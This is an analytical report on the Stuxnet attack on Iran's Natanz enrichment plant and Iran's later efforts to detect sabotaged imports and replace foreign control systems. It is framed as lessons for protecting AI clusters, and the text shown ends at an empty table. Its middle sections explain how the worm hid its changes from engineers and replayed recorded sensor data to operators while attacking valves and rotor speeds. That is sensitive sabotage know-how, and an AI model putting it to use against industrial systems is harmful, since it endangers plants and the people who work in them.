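# How Iran Tried to Protect Its Nuclear and Industrial Facilities after Stuxnet, and What That Suggests for AI Clusters

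## Stuxnet and the weaknesses it exposed at Natanz

Stuxnet is a computer worm designed to damage the gas centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda discovered it in June 2010. Press reports attribute it to a joint American and Israeli operation, which neither government has openly admitted. In the following years, Iran distrusted foreign suppliers, tested imported parts, promoted Iranian-made control equipment, built up a national network, hunted for spies and restricted international inspectors. How well these measures worked matters to the owners of AI clusters (large groups of linked chips that train and run AI models), who may one day face similar saboteurs.

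### How computers run an enrichment plant

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a gas, uranium hexafluoride, so fast that the heavier and lighter atoms begin to separate. One machine enriches the gas very little, so at Natanz Iran linked 164 of them into a cascade of 15 stages, each feeding the next. The centrifuges were IR-1s, an old European design that Iran had acquired through a Pakistani smuggling network, and they broke often.

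Natanz controlled its thousands of centrifuges with programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and switch motors, valves and pumps. The German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner (2013) reconstructed the setup in *To Kill a Centrifuge*. One Siemens model, the S7-417, handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades. A smaller one, the S7-315, set the rotor speeds of a single cascade through frequency converters, which are programmable power supplies that set a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its current.

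A PLC has no screen or keyboard, so an engineer writes its program on an ordinary Windows laptop, using a Siemens package called Step 7, then connects the laptop by cable, loads the program and unplugs. Operators in the control room watch the plant through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software that displays and commands many controllers. The attack depended on the fact that SCADA can show only what the controllers send it.

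Many refineries and power stations buy controllers and operator stations as one integrated package, called a distributed control system (DCS). Natanz instead had Siemens controllers and monitoring software that looks custom-built. It is unclear who wrote the software. Langner expected it to be the work of trusted Iranian developers, but nearly all the labels on the screens are in English and the dates are in American order.

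All these kinds of plants rely on integrators, contractors who select, program and install the control systems and carry their laptops from client to client. The controls at Natanz were also air-gapped, meaning they had no network connection to the internet.

### The attack, step by step

The oldest known version of Stuxnet, 0.5, was in circulation by November 2007. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, found that it spread only through Step 7 project files, in which an engineer keeps a controller's program. When someone put a USB stick into an infected computer, the worm altered any project archives on the stick, and the next engineer to open one infected their own computer. Versions from June 2009 onwards spread far more aggressively. They also copied themselves across local networks and removable drives, and between them used four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet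 patched. Langner guesses that the attackers made this change because they had lost their direct route to the laptops of authorised staff, or because other contractors, whom they could not reach, looked after the rotor drives.

Once on a computer with Step 7, the worm looked for one particular plant. Version 0.5 read the labels that engineers give to valves and sensors and accepted only a pattern such as PV-A21-8-160, which means a valve in module A21, cascade 8, centrifuge 160. The permitted numbers matched Natanz, including its cascades of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. According to the *Stuxnet Dossier*, the main technical analysis by the American antivirus company Symantec, the later versions looked for an S7-315 controller with a certain communications card and at least 33 frequency converters made by Vacon in Finland or Fararo Paya in Tehran. Controllers that did not match received no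 sabotage code.

Stuxnet reached the PLC by replacing the single library file that Step 7 uses to communicate with it. The replacement passed calls to 93 of the original's 109 functions straight through and intercepted calls to the other 16, including those that read and write code. An engineer who read the program back from an infected PLC would therefore see it without Stuxnet's changes.

Stuxnet 0.5 attacked the centrifuges through the plant's protection equipment. Because IR-1 centrifuges failed so often, Iran had given each one three fast valves that cut it off when it began to vibrate, and each stage an exhaust valve to bleed off excess pressure. The malicious code recorded normal sensor readings, then shut the fast valves on most of the centrifuges in six of a module's 18 cascades while gas kept flowing in. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), from the Institute for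 Science and International Security, reports that this cut off 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade, leaving 54 to take the gas. The institute, a Washington research group, estimates the normal pressure at the rotor wall at 20 to 30 torr. Uranium hexafluoride turns solid at about 130 torr. One of the conditions for ending the attack was a fivefold rise in pressure, to between 100 and 150 torr, which is enough, or nearly enough, to deposit solid material on a spinning rotor and unbalance it.

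The later versions of Stuxnet changed rotor speeds. After recording normal operation for about 13 days, the code raised the converters' frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. About 27 days later it lowered the frequency to 2 hertz, a near standstill, in a phase lasting 50 minutes, then raised it to 1,064 hertz and repeated the cycle. Spinning too fast strains the rotor wall, and slowing down and speeding up takes the rotor through critical speeds at which it shakes.

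Whether the rotors ever reached 1,410 hertz is less certain than popular accounts suggest. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, also from the Washington institute, calculated how fast they could have spun. The converters gained 0.3525 hertz per second, or about 317 hertz in 15 minutes. From a starting speed of 1,007 or 1,064 hertz, the rotors would have reached 1,324 or 1,381 hertz. That is below the roughly 1,400 hertz at which the aluminium fails outright, but they might have passed a resonance that would break the rotor anyway.

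Langner insists that only Stuxnet's valve attack played back recorded data, although most retellings say both attacks did. The valve attack looped 21 seconds of normal readings to the control room and to any software alarms. The cruder speed attack suspended the controller's real program, so the stored speed values stopped updating and any screen displaying them would have shown the old figures. Those figures would have looked normal because rotor speed is supposed to be constant.

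The attack left traces. Langner thinks that staff without ear protection could have heard 164 rotors slow down and speed up again. Where the plant used Siemens monitoring software, infected computers would have queried the controllers every five seconds, and he says a proper laboratory could not have missed that traffic. A search for one file name would have identified an infected engineering laptop. But a former member of Iran's computer emergency team told him that in 2010 the team ran no tests of its own and followed the foreign researchers' findings.

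### How much damage it did

The usual figure of about 1,000 centrifuges comes from a paper that Albright and his co-authors marked as preliminary. They worked from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors count cascades at Natanz. In one module, A26, 12 cascades were enriching in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected centrifuges in 11 of the module's 18 cascades. Those 11 cascades held 1,804 centrifuges. The paper puts 1,000 at just over a tenth of the peak number installed, but does not show how it gets from 1,804 to 1,000.

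IR-1 centrifuges broke even without sabotage, at a rate of up to ten per cent a year according to officials close to the IAEA. At that rate, the roughly 5,900 machines spinning in November 2009 would lose about 150 in three months. A loss of 1,000 is several times the normal rate, so something went badly wrong in A26.

It is harder to say whether Stuxnet was the cause. The best evidence is a frequency in its code, 1,064 hertz, which is almost exactly the nominal frequency of the IR-1. However, Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used either of the two makes of converter, and they could not rule out a batch of badly made centrifuges. They still judged Stuxnet a reasonable explanation. The only hint of the earlier valve attack is the poor performance that the Institute for Science and International Security saw in 2007 and again around the start of 2009, which incompetent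 operation would explain just as well.

Iranian officials gave two contradictory accounts within a week. On 23 November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the nuclear programme, said a virus had reached the nuclear sites more than a year earlier and that vigilant staff had stopped it before it did any harm. On 29 November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said it had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". Neither account fits the inspectors' figures very well.

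The setback was temporary. Output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, though it stayed well below what the machines should have produced. Iran kept a large stock of spare centrifuges, and Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), a digest of press reporting, describes hundreds of new machines arriving to replace the lost ones. It also cites a draft report by the Washington institute, which concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. Langner estimates that the attack set the programme back two years. He believes the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out and make Iran's engineers doubt themselves, in which case the modest number of centrifuges destroyed does not mean the attack failed.

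### The first victims were Iranian contractors

Each copy of Stuxnet kept a log of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used the logs in 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran, but did not name them. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, named them in *Stuxnet* (2014), with varying confidence.

| Organisation | Business | First infections | Confidence in the name |
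|---|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic, Isfahan | Automation for steel and power plants | June 2009, April 2010 | High |
| Behpajooh, Isfahan | Industrial automation | June 2009, March and May 2010 | High; the network bore its name |
| Neda Industrial Group | Automation for power, cement, oil and gas | July 2009 | Beyond doubt |
| Control-Gostar Jahed, Tehran | Design and programming of PLCs and DCSs | July 2009 | Nearly certain |
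| Kala Electric, or possibly Kala Naft | Kala Electric: centrifuge development and testing | May 2010 | Kala Electric only the most probable |

The first four are integrators or similar firms. Control-Gostar Jahed's stated purpose was to localise automation technology, which Iran later promoted as a defence. These firms held drawings and controller programs for much of Iranian industry, so attackers could infect them to spy as well as to deliver malware.

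It is not certain how the worm got into the five companies. Foolad Technic was first infected about 12 hours after the attackers finished building the worm, and Kaspersky thinks this almost rules out a USB stick for that infection. The logs don't prove that any of the five passed it on to Natanz, though Kaspersky says the approach probably succeeded. An Iranian supplier could deliver a foreign attack without knowing it, and the attackers seem to have thought such firms were a good way in, since it is otherwise hard to explain why they hit Behpajooh three times and Foolad Technic twice.

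### Five weaknesses

Iran's later measures make most sense as answers to five separate weaknesses, and Stuxnet is not equally good evidence for all of them.

The obvious weakness was reliance on foreign equipment. Iran obtained Siemens controllers of this general type in 2002 or 2003, but Siemens later stopped selling to it, so Iran could get more only by smuggling. Stuxnet attacked the controllers through legitimate product features, which left Siemens no simple bug to patch, and Iranian officials later accused the company of helping the attackers. But buying Iranian equipment would not have taken a plant off the worm's target list, which included converters from Tehran.

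Iran's worry about altered parts predated Stuxnet. Langner writes that saboteurs had already been supplying Iran with doctored mechanical and electrical equipment, and Albright and colleagues cite a January 2010 New York Times report that a foreign intelligence operation had tampered with power units Iran bought in Turkey. In this kind of attack, known as supply-chain sabotage, someone changes the equipment before it reaches the buyer. No published analysis of Stuxnet relies on a doctored part to explain how it worked. But Ahmadinejad spoke of software that the enemy had "installed in electronic parts", so Iran's leaders may have seen the two threats as one.

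In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked traffic to the worm's command servers, and from 22 August new Iranian infections stopped appearing in Symantec's data. The attackers could no longer monitor or update the worm over the internet, but code already on a controller kept running because it didn't need further instructions. The air gap had failed earlier because people carried laptops and USB sticks across it.

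Those people are the fourth weakness. Security planners had long worried about the malicious insider, but Langner argues that insiders who help without knowing it matter far more, and guards at Natanz evidently let contractors plug their machines into the most sensitive systems. (Later press reports also describe a human agent who helped on purpose.)

Last, outsiders could see a good deal of the plant. Iranian television and official photographs of a presidential tour in 2008 showed control-room screens in enough detail for Langner to work out the arrangement of the cascades. After he published it with red lines marking the borders between stages, similar lines appeared on the operators' screens in later footage. IAEA reports also gave the public a rough count of the damage. But Iran had never told the IAEA which converters it used or let inspectors see the controllers closely enough to identify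 them. The attackers apparently knew these details anyway, so shutting out inspectors would not have kept the details from them.

Four Iranian bodies shared the work of protection. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) runs the nuclear programme and its plants. The Passive Defence Organization, under the General Staff of the armed forces, handles civil defence, including protecting infrastructure from cyber attack. The Intelligence Ministry is the government's civilian security service and hunts foreign spies. The Revolutionary Guards, a military force that answers to the Supreme Leader, have their own intelligence arm, which does much of the same work as the ministry.

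## Suspicion of Siemens and checks on imported equipment

In April 2011 an Iranian general accused Siemens of giving Iran's enemies information they needed for Stuxnet. In September 2012 a senior member of parliament accused the company of hiding explosives in equipment for the nuclear programme. A plant would need different defences against leaked information and hidden explosives, so it matters which accusation, if either, was true.

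### The two charges

The general was Gholamreza Jalali, head of the Passive Defence Organization. Reuters took his remarks from the newspaper Kayhan, and Computerworld, a technology magazine, took them from the state news agency IRNA. In both versions he demanded that Siemens explain how and why it had given the enemy "information about the codes" of its SCADA software. He wanted the Foreign Ministry to lodge complaints in international courts. He also said that Iranian investigators had traced the worm to the United States and Israel, and that infected computers had sent reports to machines in Texas. He offers no evidence against Siemens in either article. The company declined to comment to Reuters and didn't reply to Computerworld.

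"Codes" could mean the software's source code, its passwords, or just a description of how it communicates with a controller. Stuxnet's makers certainly had the description, because they could not have replaced Step 7's library file without it, but they may not have needed Siemens to give it to them.

The member of parliament was Alaeddin Boroujerdi, who chaired the committee on national security and foreign policy. According to the Associated Press article *Iran accuses Siemens of nuclear sabotage*, he said Iranian experts had found tiny explosives in Siemens equipment and removed them in time. He said the explosives were meant to go off once the equipment was running, and alleged that someone had put them in at a Siemens factory. He didn't say when or how Iran had obtained the equipment, and in the article he gives no reason for blaming the factory rather than a dealer.

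Other officials made similar claims that month. Five days earlier, Fereidoun Abbasi, then head of the AEOI, had said Iran had found small explosives on timers, intended to disable key parts of its centrifuges. The Iranian news agency Fars reported that the Intelligence Ministry had displayed American, French and German equipment as proof of sabotage. World Defense Review (2012), a blog that reposted a press report on the display, notes that Fars published no photographs and did not say where it was held.

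This time Siemens replied, and it rejected the allegation. It said that it had no business ties to the Iranian nuclear programme and that its nuclear division had done no business with Iran since the 1979 revolution. Even so, the controllers at Natanz were Siemens models. The denial and most of Boroujerdi's story could both be true if someone else planted the explosives.

Two German arms-control researchers also doubted the charge against Siemens when Ruta (2012) asked them about it in *Sabotage paranoia*. Götz Neuneck couldn't imagine German industry shipping parts that might kill people, because doing so would be bad for business. Giorgio Franceschini thought the charge unlikely too, but he considered it possible that an intelligence agent had tampered with the components.

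### What the Idaho tests could have given away

Jalali's charge has more support, the best of which had appeared three months before he spoke. Broad, Markoff and Sanger (2011) reported in the New York Times article *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* that Siemens had worked in 2008 with the Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Energy Department, to look for weaknesses in a Siemens product called PCS 7. The reporters wrote that this gave the laboratory a chance to find the holes that Stuxnet exploited a year later. Siemens called the work routine. The laboratory said that it had many such partnerships and that its report on PCS 7 did not detail flaws an attacker could use, but it would not comment on its classified missions.

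The partners openly presented the project in July 2008 to a conference of Siemens customers in Chicago, and the slides survive as *Control System Security Assessments* (Edwards and Stauffer, 2008). Marty Edwards worked for the laboratory and Todd Stauffer was the marketing manager for PCS 7. According to Stauffer's slides, Siemens asked for the tests to improve the product's security, learn from the laboratory's skills and help customers meet new American regulations. Siemens was to ship a test system from Germany to Idaho Falls in May 2008. The laboratory would attack it from 1 July to 15 September and deliver a final report by 15 November.

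The test plan does look like Stuxnet. One of its seven targets was the engineering station, the computer engineers use to program the controllers. Stauffer listed as one of the lessons that the engineering system "has the keys to the kingdom". Another target called for getting into the configuration database and altering the control system without anyone noticing.

But Stuxnet can't have originated in the Idaho laboratory's tests of Siemens's product, because it existed before they began. Stuxnet 0.5, which already attacked Siemens controllers, was in circulation more than seven months before the tests, and its makers had registered a command server for it in November 2005. Control Global's *Are National Lab security assessments complete?*, an article on a trade site for control engineers, gives an earlier date of 2007 for the laboratory's assessments, but that is still more than a year after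 the server was registered.

The tests could still have helped with the later versions, since the laboratory's report was due seven months before the first of them appeared in June 2009, but it isn't clear how much. The laboratory tested PCS 7 as a complete distributed control system, which Natanz did not have. Control Global also points out that the presentation left out design flaws in the controllers that Langner and another researcher, Dillon Beresford, later identified. But a laboratory would probably not disclose its worst findings in a public talk, so the omission is only weak evidence that it missed those flaws.

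Attackers had other ways to learn about the product. Langner analyzed Stuxnet with five employees and a rack of Siemens controllers. In 2011 the testing company NSS Labs said it could take over Siemens controllers remotely and reprogram them at will. iTnews' *Researcher, Siemens lock horns over Scada exploits* quotes Siemens' objection that the researchers had worked under special laboratory conditions, with unlimited access to controllers and protocols. A government can get the same access by buying a few controllers.

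Siemens's behaviour after the discovery doesn't settle the matter either. Control Global's *Siemens Updates News on Stuxnet Virus* (2010) reports the company's statement that it learned of the malware on 14 July 2010 and offered customers a removal tool on 22 July. A guilty company would have done the same if it wanted to look innocent.

On this evidence, Siemens's role was most likely limited to making a product that other people studied and, at least once, helping them study it for ordinary commercial reasons. Neither Jalali nor the New York Times reporters produced evidence that Siemens knew of the attack. Broad and colleagues report that Stuxnet's makers had some German help, "knowing or unknowing", but they don't say whose.

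What a buyer should do depends on how the attacker operated. If the supplier is complicit, the plant needs a new one, because the maker can hide the same change in every unit and certify them all as genuine. Changing suppliers helps much less against an attacker who has studied the product, since the attacker can buy and study the replacement too, unless it is hard to obtain. Iran later promoted its own control systems. If someone alters parts on their way to the plant, the maker's other customers still have good units, and the buyer can compare a suspect unit with a good one.

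### How sanctions lengthened the supply chain

If Boroujerdi's explosives existed, someone most likely planted them between the factory and the plant. Iran's way of buying equipment gave plenty of opportunity for this. UN sanctions prohibited the sale of nuclear equipment to Iran, so the AEOI could hardly order from a German manufacturer under its own name. Yet *Iran's illicit procurement* (2015), by Project Alpha, a King's College London group that researches this trade, describes imported technology and expertise as the foundation of Iran's enrichment and heavy-water programmes. Iran therefore relied on intermediaries who bought equipment for it and lied about the destination.

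One such purchase was for the heavy-water reactor that Iran was building at Arak. An Iranian company, MITEC, asked a businessman named Hossein Tanideh to obtain three types of valve. King's College London's *Illicit procurement of German and Indian valves* says that Tanideh reportedly found and approached the manufacturers, and gave them details of false front companies once the German authorities began asking them questions. Only some of the valves reached Iran. Turkish authorities took Tanideh into custody in January 2013. By the time of King's College London's *Proliferation case study* (2014), he had disappeared, and a German court had sentenced four people over the affair.

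Other buyers also disguised their purchases. *Chinese citizen's involvement in the supply of MKS pressure transducers to Iran* (Stewart, Stricker and Albright, 2014) describes a scheme to sell pressure sensors suitable for centrifuge plants through the Chinese subsidiary of an American company. Wisconsin Project's *Illicit Procurement Network Used Firms in China, Portugal, and Turkey* summarises an American indictment alleging that agents falsified shipping documents and told US manufacturers that their goods were going to users in Portugal and Turkey. The practice seems to have continued, since Iran International's *Iran runs covert nuclear procurement network with Vienna-based front firms* (2025) reports that front companies in Vienna were buying for an Iranian military organisation.

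Intelligence services sometimes detected these buyers even when manufacturers were fooled. American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks describe an urgent effort in April 2009 to stop 111 boxes of Siemens controllers at the port of Dubai. According to one cable, the controllers were for "uranium enrichment cascades", and the United Arab Emirates blocked the shipment. American officials also asked Germany about one of the valve manufacturers, and in December 2009 German investigators wrongly told them there was nothing to worry about. A service that knows which boxes are bound for a centrifuge plant can have them stopped, or it can change the contents and send them on.

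Every extra dealer makes this easier. Suppose, as an invented example, that each dealer has a 5 per cent chance of working for a hostile service, independently of the others. A part that passes through five dealers then has about a 23 per cent chance of passing through at least one who does, compared with 5 per cent for a part that passes through only one. The risk grows with the number of dealers whatever the starting figure.

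Secrecy also prevents a buyer from making the usual checks on a purchase. A normal customer can visit the factory, watch the acceptance test and ask the maker whether a serial number is genuine. A buyer who told the maker that a pump was going to Turkey can't ask why it looks odd in Iran. If the pump then fails, the maker, a dealer, the contractor who imported it or an intelligence service may be responsible. The pump may also be a fake, or it may have failed for ordinary reasons. An official who wants to accuse someone will usually have only the brand name on the casing as evidence.

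### The laboratories and the exhibition of 2014

Asghar Zarean, the AEOI's deputy head for security, announced on 15 March 2014 that Iran had stopped several acts of industrial sabotage in the previous few months, including one at the Arak reactor. A day later, *Nuclear sabotage intercepted* (2014), an article by the Iranian news agency Young Journalists Club, reported his announcement of special laboratories at the AEOI to identify and prevent such sabotage. The article describes the laboratories as "being launched" in one sentence and "fully operational" in the next. It doesn't describe their equipment or staff, or give the number of parts they had tested.

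The details about Arak came on 17 March. Reuters' *Iran says it foiled sabotage attempt on Arak reactor* (2014) reports that someone had tampered with pumps, and that Zarean did not name the culprits or the targets of the other attacks. Niayesh, writing for the Azerbaijani news agency Trend, adds that the changes were mechanical and affected pumps in the reactor's second circuit, which removes heat from the circuit that cools the core. Zarean blamed foreigners for the sabotage and said that the contractor who imported the pumps had not known about it. If so, the contractor brought in the sabotaged pumps unwittingly, much as the Iranian firms that Stuxnet infected in 2009 unwittingly carried the worm.

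Outsiders had no way to check any of this. The reactor was unfinished, and under an interim deal with six world powers Iran had agreed not to fuel it or install the remaining components, so the pumps could not have failed in service. It is also doubtful that the laboratories found the fault. The Jordan Times' *Iran says sabotage prevented at nuclear facility* reports that Zarean credited the domestic intelligence agencies, which could mean that an informer or an intercepted message led the AEOI to the pumps. Checking equipment identified by a tip is far easier than searching a warehouse for a few bad parts.

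On 25 August 2014 Ali Akbar Salehi, by then head of the AEOI again, opened an exhibition in Tehran of equipment that he said saboteurs had altered. MEMRI's *Iranian Nuclear Chief Salehi* (2014), an American monitoring group's translation of the television report, shows parts labelled "defective" and "functional". Salehi claimed that European manufacturers had cooperated. He said their equipment went to Sandia, an American national laboratory in New Mexico, where technicians sabotaged it and released it onto the market so that it would reach Iran. He offered no evidence in the broadcast. His account is also odd, because goods released onto an open market would reach other customers as well. To target Iran, the saboteurs would have needed to know which dealer was supplying it.

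Salehi thanked the West, with some irony, for making his engineers better at their work. He said they were now suspicious of everything they bought and needed to check all of it at least once. At the same exhibition, Zarean said that staff had found malware in a new uranium conversion plant and dealt with it before the plant started up on 23 August. He again credited the Intelligence Ministry with helping, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Iran reports sabotage attempt at uranium plant*.

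A week later the AEOI let foreign reporters see some of the equipment. According to *AP Interview* (Associated Press, 2014), Zarean showed them modems and pumps from Western and Asian manufacturers and called them a small sample. An Associated Press photograph (2014) shows him sitting among valves, pumps, electric motors, modems and barometers. Experts also demonstrated a system that they said detected cyber attacks in real time, but did not elaborate on what it could do. The reporters could confirm that the equipment existed and that Zarean said saboteurs had altered it, but they couldn't tell by looking at it whether anyone had.

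The closest thing to an expert assessment is Project Alpha's *Sabotage?* (2014). Its published summary concludes that the exhibits gave new insights into what Iran preferred to buy and how, and that they exposed gaps in UN sanctions. It doesn't endorse the sabotage claim, and describes the equipment as "allegedly sabotaged". Project Alpha also corrected two of its earlier identifications. It had first taken an image from the 2012 exhibition for a new one, and now thinks that Iran probably showed the same equipment twice. It had also identified some objects as pumps that were probably centrifugal separators. If specialists had trouble identifying objects from the available images, they could hardly have used those images to confirm that someone had altered the equipment's insides.

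Iran could have asked a neutral laboratory to compare an exhibit with an identical unit from ordinary stock. That would have been much better evidence than a label reading "defective", but it might also have let the manufacturer, and then the police, identify the dealer who had supplied the part. Iran took some of that risk anyway by displaying the equipment, since export-control officials and saboteurs could learn from it what to look out for.

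### How many parts must an inspector test?

Salehi said that his engineers needed to check everything. In a plant with thousands of valves, sensors and motors, that is so much work that the operators will want to test a sample instead. Whether a sample is good enough depends on how many altered parts there are and how reliably the test detects them.

Suppose a saboteur has altered five parts in a delivery of 500. An inspector tests 50 parts at random, and we assume for now that the test always recognises an altered part. The inspector misses the sabotage only if all five altered parts are among the 450 left untested. The chance of that is 450/500 × 449/499 × 448/498 × 447/497 × 446/496, or about 59 per cent, so testing one part in ten finds at least one altered part only about 41 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, the inspector has to test 225 parts, nearly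 half the delivery.

Real tests can miss altered parts. The table gives the chance of finding at least one of the five altered parts if the test detects all, half or a fifth of those it examines, assuming that misses are independent.

| Altered parts the test recognises | 50 tested | 225 tested | All 500 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 95% | 100% |
| Half | 23% | 72% | 97% |
| One in five | 10% | 38% | 67% |

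If the test detects only half the altered parts, the inspector must examine 451 of the 500 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If it detects fewer than about 45 per cent, even testing the whole delivery won't give a 95 per cent chance.

The table also overstates the inspector's chance of success. A competent saboteur would probably alter all five parts in the same way, one that the usual tests don't reveal, so the misses would not be independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the inspector's test can detect this kind of change at all. Testing all 500 parts will then find either every altered part or none of them, and the chance of success falls from 97 per cent to 50 per cent. Adding a different kind of test, such as an X-ray after an electrical check, would help more here than testing more parts in the same way.

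An inspector who tests 225 parts without error will on average catch just over two of the five altered ones and leave the rest in the warehouse. Testing a sample therefore works only if the plant rejects the whole delivery after a single find, which is difficult for a buyer who can't easily order another. False alarms add to the difficulty. If the test wrongly flags one good part in a hundred, testing the whole delivery produces about five false alarms, as many as there are altered parts. Some of the exhibits in Tehran may have been false alarms of this kind.

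Some attacks need only one altered part. If one part in a batch of 500 is bad, inspectors who test 50 have a 10 per cent chance of finding it, even if their test never misses a bad part. They would have to test 475 for a 95 per cent chance. Sampling is therefore almost useless against such attacks, and the plant has to examine every part that could do serious harm by itself.

None of these checks would have caught Stuxnet, because every controller could have passed a laboratory test on arrival and then been infected from a laptop.

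### Explosives in a centrifuge platform

The later allegations are about this kind of single, destructive object. In January 2025 Mohammad Javad Zarif, then a vice president and formerly foreign minister, said in an online interview that the AEOI had bought a centrifuge platform with explosives inside it. He blamed sanctions, saying that they forced Iran to buy through several dealers instead of from the factory, and that Israel needed to infiltrate only one of them to install whatever it liked.

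The reports differ on whether Iran's inspectors succeeded. In Iran International's *Israel rigged centrifuge technology with explosives, Iran alleges* (2025), Zarif says his colleagues detected the explosives, and the article treats the case as a previously unknown attempt with no clear date. ABC News' *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges*, an Associated Press report, translates his remark with no mention of detection. It presents the remark as an admission of how deeply Israel's intelligence agency, Mossad, had penetrated the programme, and connects it with a 2021 attack on Natanz. Zarif did not elaborate, and the interviewer did not press him.

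A similar account comes from Israel. In 2021 Yossi Cohen, the outgoing head of Mossad, all but acknowledged on television that his agency had carried out two attacks on Natanz, an explosion at a centrifuge assembly building in July 2020 and another in an underground hall in April 2021. The programme said that a saboteur had supplied the marble foundation on which the centrifuges stand, with a large quantity of explosives inside. The foundation is similar enough to Zarif's platform that they may be the same object, in which case the inspectors may have missed the explosives. Nobody has published physical evidence for either account.

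Attacks in Lebanon in September 2024 showed that such an operation is possible. Thousands of pagers and radios belonging to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports, blew up in two waves, killing 42 people according to ABC News. Iran International describes a long Israeli operation that used fake companies to supply the altered devices. Hezbollah members carried them without noticing anything wrong. Afterwards, Iran's Revolutionary Guards stopped using their own communication devices while they inspected them.

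Iran also claims to have found altered parts outside the nuclear programme. In August 2023 state television said that the authorities had stopped a Mossad plot to supply faulty missile and drone components and chips that could have made missiles explode before launch. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Uncovers Rigged Device in Nuclear Program, Similar to Pager Attack* (2025) also reports a different explanation of the April 2021 explosion at Natanz, which destroyed an electrical distribution system 50 metres underground. Alireza Zakani, then a member of parliament, said that 300 pounds of explosives had arrived inside equipment that Iran had sent abroad for repair. If he was right, the saboteurs may have got around Salehi's rule, since Salehi had spoken of checking everything that Iran purchased, which would not include equipment returning from repair.

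## Replacing foreign control systems with Iranian ones

An Iranian plant that buys its control system from a domestic supplier doesn't need smugglers, and no foreign dealer handles the finished equipment before delivery. Iranian officials and companies call this indigenization, meaning replacing foreign equipment, software or services with ones that Iranians make or control. They have announced many examples since Stuxnet, but they rarely explain how much of each system is Iranian, which mostly determines how much protection it provides.

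### What "Iranian-made" can mean

An industrial control system is a stack of products, often from different makers. The bottom layer is the chips, which run firmware, the built-in software that starts a controller and operates its hardware. The layers above are the controller, the engineering software (Step 7 at Natanz) and the operators' screens. An integrator puts everything together. A company can make any of these layers in Iran and buy the rest abroad.

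| Layer | What "Iranian-made" could mean | Sabotage it would make harder |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | An Iranian company designs or manufactures them | Hidden circuits in foreign chips |
| Firmware | Iranians write it, or copy it from a foreign device | A secret way in that a foreign maker left (a copy may keep it) |
| Controller | Iranians design the circuit boards, or only assemble them from imported parts | Explosives or altered parts inside a finished foreign unit; malware written for a foreign model |
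| Engineering software | Iranians write a replacement for a package such as Step 7 | Malware that tampers with the foreign package |
| Operator screens | Iranians draw the screens, perhaps with foreign software | Spying through foreign display software |
| Integrator | An Iranian contractor programs and installs the system | Foreign engineers who leak drawings or bring in malware |

Iran has no known commercial production of modern processors, so an Iranian controller almost certainly contains imported chips. Importing chips is less risky than importing whole controllers, because a seller of common processors can't easily tell which shipment will end up in a uranium plant unless a spy at the Iranian manufacturer tells them.

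Stuxnet attacked the engineering software and, through it, the controllers. If both had been Iranian products, the worm would not have worked until its makers wrote a new version, which would have required a copy of those products. Iranian chips or operator screens would have made no difference. An Iranian integrator would not have helped either, since the contractors that Stuxnet infected were already Iranian.

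One drawback of a rare product is that few outsiders look for its flaws. Foreign researchers could analyze Stuxnet partly because Siemens controllers were easy to buy. If the worm had attacked a controller sold only in Iran, Iranian engineers would have had to analyze it themselves.

### Keep, copy, design or buy elsewhere

Iranian plants kept their foreign equipment and protected it, copied parts of it, designed their own systems, and bought from other countries.

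The Shahid Tondgouyan company kept a distributed control system (DCS) made by the American company Emerson at a petrochemical plant in the port of Mahshahr. BEDigest's *Iranian Experts Break Another US Monopoly in Petchem Industry*, a 2021 reprint from Iran's state-run Press TV, gives the company's account. The system was obsolete and caused serious production problems, and Emerson refused to help because of sanctions. Iranian engineers spent a year programming an update, then shut down the production units one at a time to install it.

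Arya Sasol, a polymer producer, describes a similar job on the control system of one of its polyethylene units. An Iranian contractor rewrote the software package and gave the plant the original files so that staff could restore the system quickly after a failure. Such files also help against sabotage, because engineers can compare them with the running program. They would have to do this on a clean computer, because malware like Stuxnet hides its changes from engineers who view the program on an infected one.

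Copying is a way to replace one part of a foreign system without disturbing the rest. *Iran Gains Self-Sufficiency in Production of Practical Electrical Controllers* (2025), from the Iranian news agency ANA, reports a claim by the head of a small company that it has reproduced a German firm's controller for industrial valves. A copy has to behave like the original to work with the surrounding equipment, so an attacker who has studied the German controller already knows a good deal about the Iranian one.

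The most surprising choice was to buy abroad again. In July 2016, six years after Stuxnet was discovered and a few months after most economic sanctions were lifted, one of Iran's largest refineries ordered a complete process control system from the German company Bilfinger. According to Digital Refining's *Bilfinger to provide process control technology for Esfahan refinery upgrade* (2016), Bilfinger was to design, build and program the system in Germany, then ship it to Isfahan once the customer had accepted it. It is unclear whether Bilfinger finished the job before American sanctions returned in 2018. A buyer who chiefly feared Western sabotage might have gone to China or Russia instead. But unlike the nuclear programme, the refinery could order under its own name and watch the acceptance test.

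### What one Iranian company replaced

Ahar, a company in the science park at Mashhad, designs its own controls for turbines and generators. Its project list, Ahar (2024), describes in unusual detail what replacing foreign control systems has involved. The list, which is on the website of Iran's consulate in Lahore, is sales material, so nobody independent has checked it.

Ahar lists 23 projects under gas and steam turbine control and describes 21 of them as replacing an existing system. The other two are a set of water-level, air and vacuum controls in Mashhad and a supervisory system at a gas refinery. Ahar gives the "old brand" for each project.

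| Old brand | Replacement projects |
|---|---|
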